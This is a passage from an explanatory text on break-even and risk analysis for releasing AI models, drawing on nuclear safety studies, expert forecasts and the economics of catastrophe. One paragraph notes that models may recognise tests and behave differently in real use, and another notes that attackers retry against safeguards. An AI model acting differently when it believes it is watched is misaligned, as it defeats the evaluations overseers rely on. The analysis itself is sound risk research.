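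Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, defended break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). If an agency knows what a prevented death is worth but not how many deaths a rule will prevent, the break-even figure is the number of deaths officials would have to believe the rule will prevent in order to support it. Calculating this figure also shows which missing fact matters most. Sunstein accepts that the method helps much less when the agency can't put even a rough upper or lower limit on the unknown number.

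Two critics, the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, argued in 2016 that agencies should make an explicit best guess at an unknown number, even from thin data, and improve it as evidence comes in. An official who approves a rule has in effect already judged that the number is above the break-even point, and an explicit guess lets others challenge that judgment. In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling object that putting lives and health in dollars hides moral choices behind arithmetic. Using a break-even probability doesn't avoid this objection, since the analyst has to price the harm first.

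### The break-even probability for an AI model

Take another invented model. It gives 100 million users a benefit worth $100 a year each, for a total of $10 billion. It might also contribute to a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. At $13 million per death, the harm is $130 trillion. The *break-even probability* is the yearly chance of catastrophe at which expected harm exactly equals expected benefit:

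break-even probability = $10 billion ÷ $130 trillion = about 1 in 13,000

The release has a net benefit compared with no release as long as the added chance is below that figure. The figure is very sensitive to the choices made in calculating it.

| Assumption | Yearly benefit | Harm of the catastrophe | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $10 billion | $130 trillion | 1 in 13,000 |
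| Benefits ten times larger | $100 billion | $130 trillion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Users could get 90% of the benefit from a rival's model | $1 billion | $130 trillion | 1 in 130,000 |
| Catastrophe comes 30 years later, discounted at 7% | $10 billion | $17 trillion | 1 in 1,700 |
| Only US residents count, all users are American, and 4% of the dead are | $10 billion | $5.2 trillion | 1 in 520 |

Benefits ten times larger justify ten times as much risk. The last row shows how much the 2003 text's focus on US residents could matter. The analysis would report the deaths of 9.6 million people abroad separately, so the benefits in the main total would justify 25 times as much risk.

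Uplift studies can provide an estimate of added risk to compare with these figures. One in 13,000 is about 77 in a million. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe from biological misuse is 1 in 10,000 without the model, the pooled result of Active Site's laboratory trial implies an added risk of 42 in a million, and the release passes. The ratio from Zhang's written tests implies an added risk of 316 in a million, and the release fails unless safeguards stop about three quarters of misusers. If the chance without the model is only 1 in a million, the release passes with either ratio. The method can weigh small benefits to very many people against a small chance of catastrophe, but the result depends on the chance of catastrophe without the model, which has to be estimated separately.

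### Why $130 trillion is a suspect number

The harm in this example exceeds the world's yearly output of roughly $120 trillion, so nobody could pay that much to prevent the catastrophe, even if it were certain. Most people who would pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death couldn't pay $1.3 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk. The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, and scaling it up in proportion to large risks soon gives amounts that people can't pay.

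There is a good reply to this objection as long as the chance of catastrophe stays small. Suppose that everyone on Earth is equally likely to be among the dead. If the catastrophe happens, each of 8 billion people has a 1 in 800 chance of dying. At the break-even probability, each person's yearly risk from the model is then

(1/13,000) × (1/800) = about 1 in 10 million

If people value their lives at $13 million, each would pay about $1.25 a year to avoid that risk, and 8 billion payments of $1.25 come to $10 billion. This calculation doesn't use the $130 trillion figure. It also illustrates the compensation test, because the model's users could just afford to pay everyone on Earth $1.25 a year for bearing the risk.

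The $13 million figure is based on American incomes, and most of the world's people are much poorer. If the average person would pay only a fifth as much, the estimated harm falls to $26 trillion and the break-even probability rises to 1 in 2,600. Using the lower figure treats the deaths of poor people as less important, but keeping the $13 million assumes payments that many people could not afford.

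The figure also omits most of the additional harm a catastrophe would cause compared with 10 million separate accidents. Hospitals, food supplies and governments might fail, and survivors would lose families and livelihoods. Counting these losses would push the harm above $130 trillion and the break-even probability below 1 in 13,000. An honest analyst would give a range and show how the decision changes within it. Officials might also reject expected value as a decision rule when one rare disaster dominates the sum.

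### What the European Commission counted for the AI Act

The European Commission also applied the method to AI policy, publishing an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in 2021. The Commission compared options ranging from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system, and preferred binding requirements for high-risk systems with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Its review board rejected an early version of the assessment in December 2020 and accepted a revised one in March 2021.

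For an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, the Commission expected the supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked. A customer might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The expected benefits included greater safety, better protection of fundamental rights and more trust in AI, but the Commission described them mostly in words, so nobody could subtract the costs from them.

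A break-even figure can fill part of this gap. Compliance that costs €12,000 per system breaks even if it removes a 1 in 100 chance of a €1.2 million harm. A benefit that large seems plausible for software that helps run a power grid and less so for a tool that sorts job applications, unless wrongful rejections are common or each lost opportunity is valued highly.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, estimated in 2021 that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that the estimate applied a worst-case cost to far too many companies. Neither side estimated the monetary value of the harms that the Act might prevent.

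The assessment also didn't cover the duties that frontier developers now have under Article 55, because lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models only after the 2021 proposal.

### When agencies had to weigh the benefits of their own AI

Two White House memoranda come closer to a developer's situation, because they concern decisions to use particular AI systems. The first, M-24-10, issued in March 2024, applied to federal agencies' use of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

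That is a loose net-benefit test. An agency could support the expected benefit with measurements or qualitative analysis, and the memorandum set no common unit for comparing benefits with risks. An official could write that faster processing outweighed a moderate risk of error without saying how many people would wait less or receive a wrong decision.

OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21. MeriTalk describes it as largely pursuing the same goals, with an instruction to speed up federal use of AI. It has a single category of "high-impact" AI, for systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must still record the expected benefit and possible harms. They must also analyse costs, get an independent review and have an official accept the remaining risk. They had until April 2026 to comply.

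The first deadline, under M-24-10, was 1 December 2024. In the inventory of federal AI published that month, agencies listed more than 200 uses presumed to affect rights or safety, and they had obtained extra time for most of them. The Department of Homeland Security did better, reporting that 24 of the 29 such systems it already used met the requirements. But outsiders can't tell from this whether the benefits outweighed the risks, because an agency meets the requirements by carrying out the required steps. The inventory usually describes expected benefits in only a sentence or two. The delays suggest that even a loose comparison of benefits and risks is hard for an organisation that knows exactly what it wants the system to do.

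### What changes when a developer does the sum

Governments carry out most of these analyses to evaluate rules. An agency that wants to restrict a product compares its rule with a world without the rule, and counts the product's lost benefits as a cost. Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against the rule. A developer instead starts from a world without its product, so inconclusive evidence counts against releasing it.

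A company's own profits and losses also differ from society's. Suppose that the developer in the running example earns $2 billion a year from its model and is worth $1 trillion. It can't lose more than it is worth, so the worst it can suffer financially is less than 1% of the $130 trillion. Its private break-even probability is

$2 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 1 in 500

For shareholders, the release would be worth a risk 26 times as large as society should accept. The company's leaders may care about much more than shareholders, and a large enough catastrophe would kill them too, but nobody should expect a profit calculation to show whether the release is good for society.

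The requirement to consider alternatives matters more when the analyst has a product to sell. Suppose the running example's added risk is 1 in 20,000 a year. Expected harm is then $6.5 billion, and the release passes with a net benefit of $3.5 billion. If stronger safeguards would cut the risk by 90% but annoy users enough to reduce benefits by $1 billion, the net benefit would rise to $8.35 billion. An analyst who compared the release only with no release would miss this better option, as with the downloadable model. The usual safety standards won't lead a developer to compare the two versions. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk broadly enough to include opportunities, but ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for writing safety standards, deals only with harm.

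Governments have biases too. Dudley accused the Biden administration of designing parts of the 2023 draft to steer results towards its own policies. Under the next administration, the EPA projected net benefits from scrapping vehicle emissions standards. *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) reports that an analysis found a net loss of $670 billion after correcting the agency's assumptions and accounting errors.

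The White House reviews an agency's analysis, the public can comment on it, and a court can strike down a rule that rests on bad reasoning. None of this guarantees a sound number, but critics could recalculate EPA's total because they could see how the agency reached it. An AI developer has no general duty to publish a sum of benefits and harms. If it says only that its model's benefits outweigh the risks, outsiders can't find a wrong discount rate or a missing alternative, or work out how large a chance of catastrophe the company was willing to accept.

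## Bounding the chance of a catastrophe that tests cannot observe

The hypothetical model in the break-even calculation is worth $10 billion a year to its users. It does more good than harm only if it adds less than 1 in 13,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. A developer that claims a net benefit for such a model therefore needs evidence that the added risk is below this limit.

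Waiting to see what happens can't provide that evidence. By the rule of three, n independent years without a catastrophe put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the yearly chance, so the developer would need

n ≈ 3 × 13,000 = 39,000 years

At 95% confidence, one year without a catastrophe rules out only a yearly chance above 95%, and ten such years rule out only a yearly chance above 26%. Having more users doesn't speed this up. A company with 1,000 driverless cars collects 1,000 car-years of evidence in a year, but 100 million people using the same model for a year provide only one year of evidence about a worldwide catastrophe.

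An uplift study can't settle the question either, because the added risk also depends on the base probability, which is the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the model. If a model makes misusers 2.5 times as likely to succeed, the added risk is 1.5 times the base probability. With a base probability of 1 in 100,000, the model adds a yearly risk of about 1 in 67,000 and the release passes, but with 1 in 10,000 it adds about 1 in 6,700 and the release fails. The release passes only if the base probability is below about 1 in 19,500. Engineers, insurers and forecasters have ways of estimating such probabilities.

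### Event trees and the Reactor Safety Study

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Engineers multiply the probabilities along a branch to get the chance of the accident at its end. They often estimate a safety system's chance of failing with a *fault tree*, which works backwards from the failure to the broken parts and mistakes that could cause it.

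Suppose that a reactor loses its main cooling once in 100 years and has two backup pumps, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of losing all cooling is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

Now suppose that one in ten failures of the first pump comes from a maintenance mistake that also disables the second. The chance of losing all cooling becomes 11 times as high, about 1 in 92,000. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and it is easy to overlook because each pump seems reliable when tested alone.

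*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes early attempts to estimate the chance of a nuclear accident. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric proposed calculating the chance of a disaster from the small failures that would lead to it. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures, partly because its staff had trouble imagining every way a reactor could fail. In the 1960s a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, put the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. At the lower figure, a reactor would typically run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission didn't believe the estimates, and came to see common-cause failures as a large source of the error.

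It began a much bigger study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulating reactors, published the results in October 1975. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The NRC said in its press release that a person living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

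After complaints in Congress that the study sounded too certain, the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, because of limited data, common-cause failures and some questionable statistics. The study had also examined only two reactors and dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error. In a policy statement, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

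Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its backup pumps had failed because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. The NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* notes that Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. The event trees had therefore been useful for finding dangerous sequences, even though nobody could rely on the total probability.

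Later experience gives a rough check on the total. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core-melt accidents in just over 19,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,900. That is ten times the rate in the 1975 study, although the count includes reactors worldwide with very different designs, and Visualizing Energy argues that the current risk is significantly lower. Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis panel, said in 2015 that the study's accident frequencies had turned out "more or less right". After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, critics complained that calculated risks were far below the observed accident rate. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the NRC uses such calculations but never bases a decision on them alone.

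An analyst could draw an event tree for AI misuse with five steps: someone decides to attempt an attack, gets past the model's safeguards, receives correct help, carries out the work and avoids detection. Developers have some data on the middle three steps but hardly any on how many people would try. If each of the five probabilities could be three times too high or too low, and all the errors went the same way, the result would be wrong by a factor of 243. If the errors were independent, the likely error would be closer to a factor of 12. Even then, if the estimate were 1 in 50,000, the true probability could be anywhere from 1 in 600,000 to about 1 in 4,200, and whether the release should pass could depend on where in that range it fell.

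The five steps also have common causes. A well-funded group is more likely than a lone amateur both to get past the safeguards and to succeed at the later steps. Multiplying the average probabilities of the steps would therefore underestimate the risk.

### Writing scenarios for insurers to price

An event tree can include only accidents that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to record it. Nobody has a comparable list of the disasters AI might cause.

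Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios, including what might cause and prevent each catastrophe. Insurance underwriters would then estimate each scenario's probability and cost, and the two groups would repeat the process regularly. Multiplying each scenario's probability by its cost and adding the results gives an expected yearly loss. Keeping the groups separate is important because people who have spent weeks on a frightening scenario are poor judges of its likelihood. Each detail they add makes the scenario less likely to come true but often makes it feel more believable.

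The proposal builds on an exercise that US insurers already do. The federal terrorism insurance programme gives them hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, and asks how much they would have to pay out. The insurers estimate the losses from each attack but not the chance that it happens. Underwriters pricing an AI catastrophe would have to estimate both, without any past claims to guide them.

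The total would also leave out every catastrophe that the first team failed to imagine. Even if the probabilities of the imagined ones were perfect, the total would be a lower bound on the risk, and a developer needs an upper bound to show that a release passes. Scenarios are more useful for finding dangers that nobody has tested for.

### Asking experts

Forecasters can estimate the base probability directly. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It also asked 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, and the two groups gave similar answers.

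| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protected models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

At $13 million per death, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people does $1.3 trillion of harm, so a benefit of $10 billion a year breaks even with an added risk of about 0.77 percentage points a year. Subtracting the medians suggests that AI able to help half of non-experts would add 0.95 points without the protections, which is above that limit, and 0.1 points with them, which is below it.

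The comparison understates the possible harm, because an epidemic above the threshold could kill far more than 100,000 people. But it also puts the developer at a disadvantage, because the forecasts cover the effect of all AI systems while the $10 billion comes from a single model. Part of the protection would also come from a law on screening orders, which a developer can't put in place by itself.

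A median does not show how much forecasters disagree. In its later survey about Active Site's laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people for the probability of a similar outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning that the models had helped novices less than expected, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The new median was 0.2%, and the range narrowed considerably. The evidence probably caused some of this narrowing, but the forecasters had also seen each other's answers and may have deferred to the group.

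Expertise in virology didn't obviously make forecasts of the trial's results more accurate. The median virologist predicted that 40% of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, while the median superforecaster predicted 16%. The actual figure was 5%. Both groups of forecasters were small, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

Forecasters also seem unsure how much a new AI ability should change their estimates. OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025, although most participants in the first study hadn't expected this until after 2030. The condition for the 1.5% forecast had therefore already been met when the later survey began, yet that survey's median forecast was 0.3%, one-fifth as high. The two studies may have surveyed different people, or forecasters may have found the test less alarming once a model had passed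 it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026, about an even larger disaster in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. For 2100, the estimates were 2% and 10%.

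If each death is valued at $13 million, 800 million deaths amount to a loss of about $10 quadrillion. If all AI together brought benefits of $10 trillion a year (an invented figure), the break-even probability of such a catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. Spread over roughly four years, the slow-progress forecast is about 1 in 5,000 a year, which is below break-even, and the rapid-progress forecast is about 1 in 400 a year, which is above it. Neither forecast isolates the risk that comes from releasing one more model.

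A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. An expected-value calculation that gives every answer equal weight uses the mean, and using it instead of the median more than triples the estimated risk.

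Kauk also asked 241 language models the same question. Their answers varied much less than the researchers' did, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models were probably trained on published surveys of experts, so treating their answers as separate evidence would count the same opinions twice.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A developer might avoid surveys by producing a careful technical argument that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the chance of catastrophe only if the argument is sound. The full chance is

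P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 100. Then

P(catastrophe) ≈ 1/1,000,000,000 + (1/100 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in 100,000

The resulting risk is 10,000 times the figure in the analysis. In Ord and colleagues' own example, the risk if the analysis is flawed is 1 in 1,000, which gives a total risk of about one in a million. The chance that the analysis is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is, sets a floor on the total, and a smaller estimate in the analysis doesn't lower that floor. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist's spoken remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 1 in 10^40, but no human argument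 is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

The invented release would still pass with a floor of 1 in 100,000. If the analysis had a 1 in 100 chance of being seriously flawed, the floor would be 1 in 10,000 and the release would fail. For the release to pass, that chance would have to be less than 1 in 130.

Ord and colleagues look for evidence of how often scientists make mistakes. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. Even careful experts in a well-understood field can leave something out. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium.

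A close parallel to an AI release is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Physicists had calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would make the whole argument flawed about 0.3% of the time. It did have a flaw, because it used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety when people can only ever observe a planet that has survived. The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the mistake, they got an even lower bound on the risk, below one in a trillion a year.

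A flaw in the analysis therefore doesn't mean there is a danger. The risk if the analysis is flawed is the least reliable number in the formula, and Ord and colleagues admit it is the hardest to estimate. For AI, the obvious source for this number is expert forecasts, so a developer that used a technical argument to avoid forecasts would still need them to calculate the floor on the risk.

Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty about an analysis is more likely to raise a very low risk estimate than to lower it, because almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. They also argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A developer whose model could plausibly assist an attack can't rely on this argument, because withholding the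 model would not be equally likely to cause one.

Several independent arguments for the same conclusion can justify a lower estimate of the chance of catastrophe than any one of them could alone. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge and so be detectable in nature, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed old stars that still exist. An AI developer might similarly argue that its model lacks an important ability, that its filters would block most misuse, and that attackers would struggle with the laboratory work. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a million. But arguments about the same model are rarely independent. If testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities, they could be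 wrong about both what it knows and how much it helps with laboratory work.

### Attackers, test recognition and new versions

Event trees assume that each branch has a reasonably stable probability, but people who want to misuse a model have a reason to change it. Unlike a broken pump, they look for ways around safeguards, and they can try again after a refusal. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Successful methods can also spread, so a safeguard that worked well during testing may soon work badly.

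Models can also sometimes recognise that they are in a test, which matters most for the risk that a model causes harm on its own. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, the rule of three bounds the chance of bad behaviour at about 1 in 3,300 in situations that resemble the tests. But if the model can tell the tests from real use and behaves differently, neither this result nor more tests of the same kind can bound the chance of bad behaviour in real use.

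Evidence about an old version may not apply to a new one. Nuclear engineers could learn from 19,000 reactor-years because many reactors ran for decades, but developers replace AI models within months. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's abilities depend on its prompts, the tools connected to it and the other systems it works with, and they consider methods for anticipating misuse immature for this reason. Even if the model stays the same, a bound on the risk at launch may no longer hold when someone connects it to a better tool.

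### What a rough bound can settle

There is a good case for estimating the risk even without tests that can observe it. When doing nothing is also a choice with consequences, people have to use rough expert estimates because nothing better exists. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out in an argument about AI risk that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large trials to rely on. In 1979, the NRC similarly let its staff use the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities to compare alternative designs, as long as they took the criticisms into account, but told them not to make those probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision.

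Comparisons are easier because some of the unknowns cancel out. If one set of safeguards stops 90% of misusers and another stops 99%, the second leaves a tenth as much added risk, whatever the base probability. When the better safeguards also make the model less useful, the base probability matters again, but a rough range may be enough. The table shows a range of risks for the stronger safeguards from the break-even example, which cut the added risk by 90% but reduce benefits by $1 billion a year.

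| Added yearly risk with ordinary safeguards | Net benefit, ordinary safeguards | Net benefit, stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $9.87 billion | $8.99 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $8.70 billion | $8.87 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | −$3.00 billion | $7.70 billion |
| 1 in 5,000 | −$16.00 billion | $6.40 billion |

If the developer knows only that the risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, it can't tell whether releasing the model with ordinary safeguards does more good than harm. But at both ends of the range, releasing it with the stronger safeguards does more good than harm and is better than releasing it with ordinary ones. The developer can therefore choose the stronger safeguards without narrowing the tenfold range, provided that they cut the risk by about 90%.

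Writing down estimates of the risk also shows what people disagree about. In the institute's 2026 survey, both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. Researchers can study how governments have responded to past disasters, which is more useful than arguing over whether the risk is 1% or 10%. They can't observe the catastrophe itself, so some disagreement will probably remain.

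The method works much less well when estimates vary as widely as those of the 77 forecasters. The table's first and last rows differ by a factor of 200. Stronger safeguards make the total about $0.9 billion worse in the first row and $22.4 billion better in the last. Since neither version is better across the whole range, choosing between them requires a judgment about how to act under uncertainty, though most people would probably still choose the stronger safeguards.

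## Choosing a rule when a small chance of catastrophe dominates

Two developers with the same estimates can make opposite decisions if they follow different rules for acting on a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose the model from the break-even calculation, which is worth $100 a year to each of 100 million users, adds a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The expected harm is then $6.5 billion a year, compared with benefits of $10 billion.

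| Rule | Result for this release | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Release, if no larger catastrophe is possible | The chance of a catastrophe of each size |
| Option value (count what waiting could teach) | Wait, if a year of study would reveal the danger and nobody can recall the model | How much waiting would teach |
| Limit on tolerable risk | Release under a limit on each person's risk, but not under one that tightens with the death toll | An upper bound on the risk |
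| Maximin (avoid the worst possible outcome) | Don't release, unless withholding the model could end even worse | Which worst cases are realistic |
| Limited aggregation (small gains can't add up to outweigh deaths) | Don't release, if every user's gain is small | Who gains, and how much |

### Expected value and the dismal theorem

The $6.5 billion figure is based on only one possible size of catastrophe. Suppose larger catastrophes are also possible, and each step up in size is a fifth as likely as the one before.

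| Deaths | Yearly chance | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | $6.5 billion |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | $13 billion |
| 1 billion | 1 in 500,000 | $26 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 2.5 million | $41.6 billion |

Expected harm is now about $87 billion, and more than three quarters of it comes from the two rows with the lowest probabilities. If each step were a hundredth as likely as the one before, the total would be only $7.2 billion and the release would pass. The result depends on how fast probability falls as disasters get bigger, which is even harder to estimate than the chance of one particular disaster.

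The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that under some assumptions a sum like this has no upper limit. He called the result the *dismal theorem*. It starts from the idea that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. In a standard formula,

value of an extra dollar = consumption^(−η)

where η, called risk aversion, sets how steeply the value rises. If η is 2, an extra dollar matters four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 16 times as much after a second halving.

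The expected value stays finite only if further halvings become unlikely quickly enough. If outcomes followed a bell curve and economists knew its exact width, each halving would be less likely than the last by an ever larger factor. The probability would soon fall more than fourfold with each halving, so the sum would be finite.

But nobody knows the width. Analysts have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and it might be much greater than they think. Averaging over that uncertainty turns the bell curve into a distribution with a *fat tail*, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance of m halvings is proportional to 1/m¹⁰. Each term in the expected value is then proportional to

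4^m ÷ m¹⁰

The terms shrink until the seventh halving, when consumption is below 1% of today's. From the eighth onwards, each term is larger than the one before, so the sum grows without limit. More observations make the tail thinner, but this only delays the growth. With 1/m²⁰, the terms start growing at the fifteenth halving. The sum measures how much people today should give up to secure one more unit of future consumption, so taken literally, it would justify giving up almost everything to reduce the risk.

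Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He made the sum finite by putting a floor under consumption, which he derived from the value people place on the survival of civilisation. The floor is about 1% of today's consumption if that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. The answer then depends heavily on this value, which nobody knows how to measure.

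In the release example, the world's population is a natural cap on losses. But an analyst who counts lost future generations might treat extinction as ten times as bad as 8 billion deaths. That would raise expected harm from $87 billion to $461 billion without changing any probability.

### What the critics answered

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, objected that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the standard formula, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000, but real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

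Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail makes the expected value infinite only if risk aversion is high enough. In his simplified version, risk aversion must exceed one plus a number that measures how thin the tail is. He estimated that number from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15% it was 4.2, so risk aversion would have to exceed 5.2, which is higher than economists normally find.

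That evidence is weaker for the worst disasters. For falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus's estimate was only 2.4, with a wide margin of error, so risk aversion of 3.4 would be enough. That is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, gives as usual in economics. National records since 1950 also include no collapse of the whole world economy, because none has happened.

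Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, accepted that the tail might be fat but argued that the value of an extra dollar must stop rising once warming is severe enough. He compared two distributions for global warming by 2100, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed one gave a 4.1% chance of at least 10°C and the thin-tailed one 0.67%. Without a cap on the value of an extra dollar, the fat tail made the expected benefit of preventing warming infinite. With a cap that took effect at any level of warming up to nearly 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution justified more spending, because it made moderately severe warming more likely.

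Pindyck added that society faces several possible catastrophes. Even if it would pay 10% of its income to avoid any one of twelve, it couldn't pay that much for each, because the total would be 120% of its income. An AI developer that withholds a model to avoid one disaster might also be withholding a tool that could help against another.

Weitzman (2011) replied that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the particular mathematics. He had already conceded that a cap removes the infinity. His more lasting point is that analysts can't cut off the tail and assume the rest is a good approximation. The table of death tolls shows the same problem without any infinity.

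The most useful reply for a release decision is Nordhaus's observation that the theorem does not include policy choices. If an asteroid would destroy the world whatever people did, the expected loss would be enormous but irrelevant to every decision. Likewise, a developer needs to estimate only how much the release changes the risk of catastrophe, which is its marginal risk.

### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

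Economists have applied expected value to AI that could make everyone much richer or kill everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) begins with an AI that, for each year of use, raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. Americans value a year of life at roughly six times their yearly consumption, so a 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so society should use the AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and society should stop at once.

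As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more. In this model they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk then equals the gain from growth. If the value of extra consumption falls slowly (a risk aversion of 1), that happens after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have accepted a total extinction risk of 33%. If risk aversion is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

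Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, also calculated the largest one-time extinction risk worth accepting to get the technology rather than continue with ordinary growth of 2% a year.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

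When risk aversion is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk, because happiness in the model has an upper limit and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. That limit doesn't apply to the benefit of longer lives. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and those added years directly offset the years extinction would take away.

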